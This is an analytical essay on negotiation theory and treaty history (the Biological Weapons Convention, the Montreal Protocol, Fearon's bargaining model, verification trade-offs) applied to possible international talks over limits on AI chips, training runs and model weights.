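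In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, and he asked for nothing in return. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, with a procedure for the UN to investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

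The Biological Weapons Convention fits the pattern seen in laboratory experiments more closely than the test ban does. The United States gave up its biological arsenal before the main bargaining began, so it could not later offer the arsenal in exchange for inspections. The parties then settled quickly on a text they could all accept and barely explored verification. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program into the largest any country had ever run. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

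It is much less clear that the United States could have gotten a better deal. American officials thought that biological weapons had little military value and that nobody could verify a ban on them, because a small laboratory can produce an agent and the same equipment makes vaccines. The Soviet Union had just spent a decade resisting inspectors in the test-ban talks. If Nixon had kept the weapons as a bargaining chip, there would probably have been no treaty.

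States later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that included declarations and facility visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would not catch cheaters but would expose its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets. The effort collapsed because the negotiating group worked by consensus. States took up the question again in a new working group in 2022.

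Negotiators set chemical weapons aside in 1971 and needed two more decades to produce the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has its own inspectorate. The delay may deserve little of the credit for this apparent success, since the Cold War ended in the meantime and chemical weapons require larger quantities of material that inspectors can count.

### The Montreal Protocol: a modest start

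In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The United States had proposed cutting them by 95%, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a cap on production. The parties split the difference, agreeing on a 50% cut within a year of opening formal talks.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol left much unexplored. The protocol covered only five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. It gave poorer countries extra time but no reliable funding, and China and India stayed out. The parties later returned to these gaps repeatedly. The table shows some of what they asked of industrialized countries.

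| Year and place | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve the five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze the halons |
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000 and pay into a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End CFCs by 1996 and limit their first substitutes |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut a later group of substitutes that warm the climate |

China and India joined after the parties created the fund. The governments found this trade of money for participation three years after their compromise, although a hasty compromise is said to keep negotiators from finding such trades.

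The treaty text made the second search easier. It required a scientific and economic review at least every four years, starting in 1990. If the parties could not reach consensus on faster cuts to chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for enough of the world's consumption could impose them on everyone. The least enthusiastic party therefore could not set the pace, which it would have done under Underdal's law. An early settlement need not end the search if the parties schedule further reviews and make changes hard to block.

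It also helped that in 1988 scientists reported ozone losses well beyond what the negotiators had expected, and the chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Psychology may also have played a part. Odell cites a study that explains changes in the European Community's position by whether its governments saw themselves as facing a gain or a loss.

### Osgood's case for conceding first

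The psychologist Charles Osgood argued in 1962 that hostile states can begin to cooperate only if one of them concedes without waiting for a bargain. In his plan, known as GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), a government announces a conciliatory step, invites a response, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything. The step has to be easy to check and too small to endanger the country that takes it. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival exploits the gesture, the government retaliates in proportion and then tries again.

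A small gesture can be worth making even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose A and B have no deal, so each is at its reservation point of 40. A can open one data center to inspectors and lose 2 points. If this leads to the trade of inspections for chips, A ends up with 80, a gain of 40. The gesture is worth making if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies 40*p* > 2, so A breaks even at one chance in twenty. If A has to make ten such gestures before B responds, it loses 20 points and needs an even chance of success to break even.

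Experiments give the plan some support. Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists had people play repeated games in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. The partner was programmed to announce cooperative moves and then make them. In several of these experiments, people cooperated more with this partner than with less conciliatory ones. Results from price bargaining are more mixed. MacMurray and Lawler's buyers at first reciprocated a soft seller's concessions, but in the end conceded more to the tough seller. Participants in Druckman's simulated conference likewise said that tough opponents made them more flexible than soft ones did.

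In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure, and the governments agreed to a conference of scientists on how to monitor a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that a moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The unilateral announcement had led to serious talks and a real pause in testing, but the pause ended after the governments failed to agree on verification.

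Supporters of Osgood more often cite June 1963, when Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the treaty followed within two months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". The speech probably improved the mood, but it cannot have caused the Moscow talks, because they had already been agreed when Kennedy announced them in it.

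Later attempts had mixed results. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 but resumed them in 1987 because the United States had kept testing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and about a week later Gorbachev responded with similar cuts, sooner than any negotiation would have produced them. By then, however, the two governments were no longer really enemies, so the exchange is weak evidence of how to start cooperation between hostile states.

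Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons shows the limit of Osgood's method of using unilateral concessions to invite reciprocation. The Soviet Union responded by joining the Biological Weapons Convention and then violating it in ways that others could not readily detect. Osgood's plan depends on his requirement that each side be able to check the steps taken.

His advice conflicts with the laboratory findings less than it appears to. If A offers an even split, B can accept it and end the search. But if A opens one data center to inspectors, B has no settlement to accept, and both sides still have nearly everything left to trade. Distrustful governments may therefore do well to make small concessions early to get talks going, and to delay large ones until they know each other's priorities.

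### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Many diplomats defend a weak first treaty as a foundation for a stronger one. Members get used to working together, experts build a shared body of evidence, and governments that have joined find it awkward to leave. Odell cites research by Bertram Spector and William Zartman, who concluded that states that have set up a regime tend to stop trading concessions and start solving problems together. But he adds that states plainly still compete for advantage in the Security Council, the WTO and the EU.

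George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little of them. Their paper, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, is the best-known challenge to scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had inferred from high compliance that help and persuasion work better than punishment. For example, an expected penalty of 3 points will deter a state from cheating on a shallow agreement if cheating gains it 2 points, but not from cheating on a deeper one if cheating gains it 20. On this view, a treaty can become deeper only if its enforcement becomes stronger.

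The three treaties are broadly consistent with the argument. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. The other two treaties had no comparable restriction, but the Montreal Protocol also differs from them in several other ways.

| | Test ban of 1963 | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
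| Can other states detect violations? | Usually, from outside the country | Rarely | Partly, from data on production and trade |
| Who can block a stronger text? | Any of the three original parties | In practice, any party | For faster cuts to listed chemicals, only a large minority |
| Is it costly to stay out? | No | No | Yes, because of trade restrictions |
| Is there a regular scientific review? | No | Review conferences, but no standing scientific panels | Yes, at least every four years |
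| Do richer members pay poorer ones to comply? | No | No | Yes, since 1990 |

Three cases cannot show which features matter, so the right-hand column is not a recipe for a successful treaty. Suppose a feature has no effect and each treaty independently has it with a probability of one half. The chance that the Montreal Protocol differs from both other treaties on that feature is one in four. Someone who compared the treaties on twenty such features would expect to find five that appear to explain the protocol's success.

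The causes may also lie outside the text. Governments strengthened the protocol as industry developed affordable substitutes, while no comparable invention made it easier to inspect a biology laboratory. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts in CFCs were about as large as governments acting in their own interest would have made. If so, the first agreement required little that governments would not have done anyway, and they strengthened it later because deeper cuts had become cheaper.

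The protocol is also famous because it succeeded, and people cite it to show that modest beginnings pay off, just as they cite the Biological Weapons Convention to show the opposite. A fairer test would take every treaty from a given period, record how much each one first required of its members, and see which ones the members later strengthened. That takes decades, and long-term studies of negotiation are rare. Of the 858 empirical studies that Buelens and colleagues counted, only 15 were longitudinal.

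## Bargaining when AI capabilities are secret

The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons program while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a government could hide AI systems in a similar way. The fifth premise, that secrecy about capabilities does not overturn the effect of early concession, seems only partly true. Secrecy can make talks fail when nobody has conceded early, and it can make an early concession lead to an impasse instead of a poor agreement.

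### Priorities and capabilities

*Private information* is something that one party knows and the others cannot readily check. Negotiators in laboratory experiments have private information about their priorities, and they usually find better trades if they share it. Governments also have private information about their capabilities, such as how good their unreleased AI models are and how quickly they could train better ones.

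Revealing a capability can destroy its value. Suppose state A tells state B that its best model can break into B's military networks. B will secure the networks, and A will lose its advantage. If A instead admits that its models cannot break in, B has less reason to offer it anything. Strong and weak states may therefore both prefer to stay silent about their capabilities, although two states with different priorities can both gain by discussing those priorities.

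It is hard for a government to reveal its priorities without also revealing its capabilities. A government that readily gives up its claim to imported chips may reveal that its own factories have caught up. Package offers disclose less than open explanations, but analysts could still draw conclusions from them. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that governments that bargain hard have some reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want the largest concessions on the issues they care about most.

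### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the best-known account of how secrets spoil bargaining between states. Fearon asked why states ever fight, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two players can split $100 or go to war over it. War costs each player $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

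More generally, let *p* be the probability that A would win a war, and let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of what is at stake. If neither state likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

Fearon calls the set of deals that both states prefer to war the *bargaining range*, and its two ends are the states' reservation points. In AI talks, the alternative to a deal is more likely to be a costly race than a war, but the same reasoning applies if both sides would rather avoid that cost.

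The bargaining range can seem to disappear if the two states disagree about *p*. If each feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Rational governments should suspect from such a disagreement that each knows something the other does not. They could find a deal by pooling their information, but Fearon argues that they often don't because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide strength that it would lose by revealing.

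One of his cases is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia rejected largely because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Telling the Russians that the Japanese army was good would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it. Japan's willingness to compromise did not produce a hasty settlement, because Russia expected to get more by refusing.

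### A failure without an early concession

Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide. A is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and only A knows which. If A is strong, then without a deal A would get 60 points and B would get 15. If A is weak, A would get 30 and B would get 45. Failing to agree therefore wastes 25 points in either case. B makes one final offer, and A accepts it if it is at least as good as having no deal.

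| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | A accepts and B gets 40 | A accepts and B gets 40 | 40 |
| 30 points | A refuses and B gets 15 | A accepts and B gets 70 | 42.5 |

B makes the low offer because it yields an expected 42.5 points (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 15). The talks then fail half the time, when A is strong, even though both sides would have preferred any deal that gave A between 60 and 85 points to no deal.

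B knew that an offer of 60 would succeed but chose to gamble. The gamble raises B's average payoff by 2.5 points and lowers A's by 15, because a weak A receives 30 instead of 60. Neither side conceded early, and B did not stop searching too soon, so advice to explore more alternatives would not have helped.

A cannot solve the problem by claiming to be strong. If B believed the claim, a weak A would make it too and collect 60 points, so B ignores it. Fearon proves a similar result for a state that can announce which interests it would fight for. If making the announcement does not itself leave that state worse off, the other state will generally make the same demand whatever it hears.

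Actions that involve a sacrifice are more convincing, as long as a weak state would not want to imitate them. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilizing troops. In AI, a strong A might release a model that only a leading developer could have built, but B could then study the model and perhaps catch up.

### Can a better procedure prevent it?

The talks fail partly because B can make a final offer that A has to take or leave. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any procedure could prevent such failures. They studied a simple sale under these assumptions:

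- A seller owns one object that nobody can divide, and a buyer may pay money for it.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a certain range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both want the highest average gain and are indifferent to risk.
- Either can decline to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider adds money.

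The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states that under these conditions no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Sellers gain by overstating their value and buyers by understating theirs. A procedure could reward them for honesty, but the rewards would exceed the gains from the trade.

For example, suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. The two sides can achieve this result by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of 1/6, which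 is as much as the trades themselves are worth on average.

The theorem does not hold for every sale. For example, if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. AI talks also differ from a sale because they cover many issues, and because governments' prospects without a deal are not independent, since one government's strength is bad for the other.

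Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), adapted the method to states. In their version, both sides know that some deal is better than war, because war always does some damage. Either side can back out at any stage. They found that uncertainty about how much damage the other side would suffer is fairly harmless, because some procedures then avoid war altogether. Uncertainty about the other side's strength is worse, because if war would also do little damage, no procedure based on voluntary agreement can rule it out.

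The 100-point example gives the same result. Suppose a mediator proposes that A get 60 points and B 40, and B cannot make a lower offer. B accepts, because it would average only 30 without a deal. If failure wastes 5 points instead of 25, B would get 35 points against a strong A and 65 against a weak one. Its average without a deal is then 50, so it rejects the mediator's 40. A more ingenious procedure could not guarantee a deal either. If talks never failed, a weak A could imitate a strong one and receive the same share, so A would have to get at least 60 whether it was strong or weak. B would agree to that only if failure wasted at least 15 points.

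How well AI talks work under secrecy may therefore depend on how bad governments think an unrestrained race would be. A government that expects disaster can justify offering generous terms to a rival that might be bluffing. If it expects to do nearly as well without a deal, it will offer less and risk the talks failing, and a better chair or agenda is unlikely to change that.

### What an early concession tells the other side

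Whether B gambles depends on the probability *q* it assigns to A being strong. The low offer is worth 70 − 55*q* to B, which exceeds 40 when *q* is below about 55%.

Suppose B begins with an estimate of 60% that A is strong. It plans to offer A 60 points, since the low offer of 30 is worth only 37 to B. On the first morning, A drops a demand to look reasonable. B takes this as a hint of weakness, lowers its estimate to 50% and offers 30. A weak A accepts half of what it would have received without the concession, while a strong A walks out. When A is strong, the early concession contributes to an impasse by leading B to demand more, not by ending a search for alternatives.

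*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) explains when states will offer to settle for less than they want, even though the offer makes them look willing to concede more. If an opponent is unlikely to give way completely, a state that demands everything may get nothing, so less determined states ask for a moderate concession instead. If the opponent seems likely to give way, even weak states demand everything. A moderate demand then comes only from a state that would fight for that much, so it does not invite further pressure. Few people expect the United States or China to give a rival complete access to its AI developers, so an offer to accept partial access might well look weak.

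Trager's argument also qualifies Fearon's result about mere statements. Words can convey information when asking for more puts a likely compromise at risk. In 1859 Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm, and rejected a compromise under which Austria would pull its own troops back from the border. The demand was believable because Austria had passed up something it could probably have gotten without fighting, and the British ambassador concluded that Austria would not settle for less.

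B can also mistake a strong A for a weak one. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) notes that a strong state may benefit from surprise in a war if its opponent thinks it is weak. A strong state may also concede because it is busy elsewhere. *Rational Appeasement* (2004) uses models to show that a state with several challengers and limited resources may have to concede to one to keep enough strength to deter the others.

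Sometimes B worries more about A's intentions than about A's strength. It may fear that A will sign a limit on AI training and then cheat. In that case A wants to show that their goals are compatible, which Yoder calls *reassurance*. In *coercive bargaining*, by contrast, states want to seem harder to satisfy than they are. An early concession that would weaken A's position in coercive bargaining can therefore help A when it needs to reassure B.

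*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones are. Suppose state A gains 10 points if state B trusts it. If A is honest, it loses 2 points by opening a data center to B, but if it has a secret project inside, it loses 20. Only an honest A will open the data center, so B learns whether A is honest. But if the secret project is in another building, a dishonest A also loses only 2 points. It will then open the data center just as an honest A would, and B learns nothing. Osgood's plan for small unilateral concessions has the same problem.

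The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* support the direction of the effects in Kydd's model. But Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than showing resolve. A growing power has reason to behave well while others can still restrain it, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it will do later. Observers may also be unsure which issue a gesture concerns. If A accepts limits on commercial chatbots, B learns little about A's plans for military AI. According to *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, strict reciprocity also makes hostile states' cooperation less informative, because it gives even them a strong reason to cooperate.

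### Inspections that reveal too much

With inspections, a state could check whether another is keeping an agreement instead of relying on its word. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. The paper calls this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

Suppose A inspects B, and let *t* be the probability that A would catch B cheating. B gains 40 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if A catches it, so cheating does not pay when

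40(1 − *t*) < 10*t*, or *t* > 0.8.

The inspectors also see things that would help A in a conflict. A could gain 30*t* points by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 points, so A will keep it only if *t* is at most about 0.67. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so the two states cannot make a deal. If the inspectors saw fewer secrets, and A could gain only 20*t* points by breaking the agreement, any *t* above 0.8 would work.

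In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could let A watch so closely that A would notice any violation at once and be no worse off than without the agreement. On this view, the enormous military value of advanced AI would not by itself prevent an agreement. The argument assumes that enough access makes cheating visible, which may not be true for AI research that consists mostly of ideas.

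Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections were too limited to convince other governments that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage.

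Coe and Vaynman rely partly on what officials said about the risks of inspection. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can use secrecy as an excuse, so it may overstate those risks. Still, the pattern across cases fits their argument fairly well. States tended to limit weapons that others could monitor from outside, and accepted inspectors when they thought the security risk was small.

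### Chips, training runs and model weights

The trade-off should be worse where the restricted technology is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products or kept near other secrets. AI has nearly all these features in some form. Hospitals and armies can use the same chips, and a data center may contain a company's training methods and its customers' data. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses in order to restrict military ones.

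*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so they are among the most sensitive things an inspector could see. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check claims about AI while exposing as little sensitive information as possible.

| What a government wants to confirm | Method | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Where a rival's AI chips are | Inspectors visit data centers, count chips and install cameras | Layout and security of the sites |
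| | Chips report their location by exchanging timed signals with distant servers | Possibly only the general location |
| That nobody is running a forbidden training run | A trusted data center repeats a sample of the declared work | Code, data and training methods, if its security fails |
| | Operators restrict how much data can flow between groups of chips | Little, since inspectors need no access to the code |
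| That a model under evaluation is the one in use | A sealed area on the chip runs only code that both sides have approved | Model weights, if someone breaks the seal |

Most of these methods need years of development, so in the near term governments would have to rely on inspectors inside data centers. This makes the trade-off more severe, because on-site inspection is the kind of monitoring a secretive state has most reason to refuse.

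*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a regime. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider that risk preferable to a race toward AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task.

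The draft mainly targets chips, for good reasons. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. In this respect chips resemble the reactors and enrichment plants that produce nuclear material, which Coe and Vaynman consider relatively easy to monitor. Algorithms are harder to monitor. The draft also restricts some AI research and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Inspectors who ask researchers about their work would probably learn far more than whether the researchers are complying.

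Hardware might eventually ease the trade-off. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to confirm what the chip has done without revealing every detail. Rival blocs would have to trust the processor, so they could design it together, or each could build its own and have the chip shut down if the two processors gave different results.

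Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, to look for tampering. If a cheater had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the cheater had compromised only one device, the chance would be 0.1%. A secret training project would need many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore be much better at enforcing limits on training than at protecting weights. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, including controlled production and secure shipping.

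### What governments know about each other now

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from about three to seven months. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of around seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

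The difference in computing power seems much larger. The UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers imply that the United States has five times China's capacity. But researchers can count only the machines they know about, and computing power is an imperfect guide to how good a country's models are.

Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased models, which matter most in these talks. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose the best public American model is three months ahead of the best public Chinese one, and each country's best secret model could be anywhere from zero to six months ahead of its best public one. The United States could then be anywhere from nine months ahead to three months behind. Negotiators in Washington and Beijing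 could each sincerely believe that their own side was in the stronger position.

Governments may not know much about their own companies' models either. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because that access is tied to a release date, officials might learn late or not at all about a model that a company uses only internally.

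Such ignorance can make a deal easier. If A in the 100-point example does not know whether it is strong or weak, it expects an average of 45 points without a deal. B can offer 45, which A will accept, and keep 55. The talks fail in the original example because A knows more about itself than B does. But the 45-point offer works only if A's estimate is realistic. A government that hears about its AI industry mainly from the companies may expect 60 points whether it is strong or weak. A deal that a government accepted in ignorance may also not last once it learns that it is strong.

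### Capabilities that change during the talks

A perfect inspection would still describe only the day on which it took place. Suppose A proves that it is weak, and then has a 10% chance each month of making a breakthrough that would make it strong. After six months the probability that it has become strong is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

B is then almost as uncertain as it was before the inspection. Diplomats who agreed on terms in January might find that by July nobody trusts the facts they relied on.

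Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states must monitor each other more closely when they can arm more quickly, which makes the trade-off worse. Finke reports that the fastest data center for leading AI models took about four months to build, and he recommends that states give the same notice before leaving an agreement. He chose that period so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly built enough computing power to rival them. A limit on computing power also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

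Rapid change also makes promises less reliable. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states cannot always commit to a deal that both prefer to war. If A is weak today but expects to be strong next year, it may sign for 30 points now and demand 60 later. B can foresee this and may prefer to act while it still has the advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this commitment problem is more dangerous than private information and could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Proof of A's present capabilities would not remove B's fear and could increase it, for example by showing that A was close to a breakthrough.

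On the other hand, revealing information that goes out of date quickly also does less harm. Governments might let each other's inspectors test a model from the previous year, whose methods rivals have largely matched. The test would reveal little about who is ahead now, but both sides could find out whether their testing equipment works, and whether it leaks secrets, before using it on anything more valuable.

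## What states could trade in AI talks

The sixth premise is that AI talks contain good trades to find. Without them, better information about rivals doesn't help. Early concession wastes joint gain only where governments rank the issues differently, as A and B did. Public statements suggest a clear difference in rankings between the countries that lead in AI and developing countries, and a less clear one between the United States and China.

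### What governments say they want

Before the UN Global Dialogue met in July 2026, its organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The table summarizes what the main parties say they want and resist. The middle column is an inference about what each could offer.

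| | Wants most | Could offer | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep its lead, sell its technology to partners and keep advanced models from terrorists | Advanced chips, leading models, testing methods | Global governance of AI |
| China | Fewer export controls and wide use of its open models | Open models, training, rare earths | Technology controls in the name of national security |
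| European Union | Rules based on human rights, and computing capacity of its own | Access to a large market, experience with AI law | A race to the bottom on safety |
| Middle powers | Less dependence on either superpower | Research, pooled computing power | A forced choice between American and Chinese systems |
| Developing countries | Finance, technology and skills | Data, growing markets, adoption of safety rules | Rules that only the most advanced countries write |

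The United States has taken the bluntest position. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026).

In a speech in Shanghai that July, President Xi promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and criticized "overstretching the national security concept". *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials offering such models and training to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere. A US State Department spokesperson replied that these partnerships lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure.

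The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" for developing countries. It requests finance, technology transfer, and respect for sovereignty and "policy space", the freedom to choose one's own rules. It supports safe and trustworthy AI but adds that countries need concrete help to put such principles into practice. China joined the statement alongside countries that want technology, and it also supplies technology to them.

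The EU told the same meeting that it bases its approach on international human rights law and is building a "sovereign AI ecosystem". The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also stresses timely information-sharing about the most advanced AI. Neither the EU nor the G77 asked for inspections. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), middle powers face an awkward choice between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, and some are pooling computing power to avoid it.

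Nearly all parties want sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. The EU wants its own computers, the G77 wants freedom from rules set by others, and the United States wants other countries to run American technology within their own borders. A government that mainly wants its own data center might accept foreign chips and some conditions on their use, but one that objects to outside rules would find those conditions harder to accept.

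Misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups causes much less disagreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds the same four worries in many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. Rules on reporting accidents are also converging. New York requires companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting too. Governments may be less willing to notify one another, because a report can reveal a weakness.

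These statements show what governments emphasize, but not how much they would give up to get it. They are also opening positions, which a delegation that expects to bargain has reason to exaggerate. The table is therefore much weaker evidence of a possible trade than a point table from a laboratory negotiation.

### Which issues governments treat as values

Laboratory pairs reached higher joint gains when they negotiated over interests than over values. AI talks involve both.

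| Issue | How governments tend to treat it |
|---|---|
| Chips, computing power, finance and training | As interests |
| Access to models | Mostly as an interest, though China also presents openness as a principle |
| Incident notification | As an interest |
| Verification | As both, because inspections threaten secrets and sovereignty |
| Freedom from outside rules | Mostly as a value |
| Human rights | As a value, especially in the EU |
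| Human control over weapons | As a value |

Interests and values are not fixed categories. A government can gain by presenting an interest as a value, because others will hesitate to ask what it would accept in exchange for giving it up. China's support for open models, for example, may be sincere, but it also spreads Chinese technology.

Governments can agree on values without trading them. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

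### Four proposed exchanges

American experts most often discuss a "chips for safety" exchange, in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. China would gain computing power, and both countries would face less danger from Chinese models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington should reject any such deal. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose offering better chips in return for limits on China's open models.

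The obvious American objection is that the chips would help China catch up, and that Washington could not take them back if China broke its promise. Beijing would probably see limits on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States might also give up chips for something China would do anyway. Singer reports that China has begun to invest more in AI safety, and that the Shanghai AI Lab now has its own tests for extreme risks.

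Washington has since given up some of this bargaining power for money. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). This resembles an early concession, since the United States might have traded access to the chips for safety measures. But Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of the chips, so Beijing might not have offered much for them.

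"Chips" may also be too broad a category. An analysis from Fudan University describes an American government that wants both to keep its lead and to let companies sell their second-tier advanced chips. If Washington loses little by selling older chips and a lot by selling the newest ones, it could offer the older chips in a trade and withhold the newest. Governments with seemingly opposite interests on an issue can sometimes find a trade by dividing it into parts.

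In a second exchange, developing countries would adopt safety rules in return for a share of AI's benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international safety project could license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared resources and technology as a way to attract countries that are not leaders in AI. Those countries would gain the capacity they prioritize. The leaders would benefit from having safety rules apply in more countries, since a terrorist could misuse a model from anywhere.

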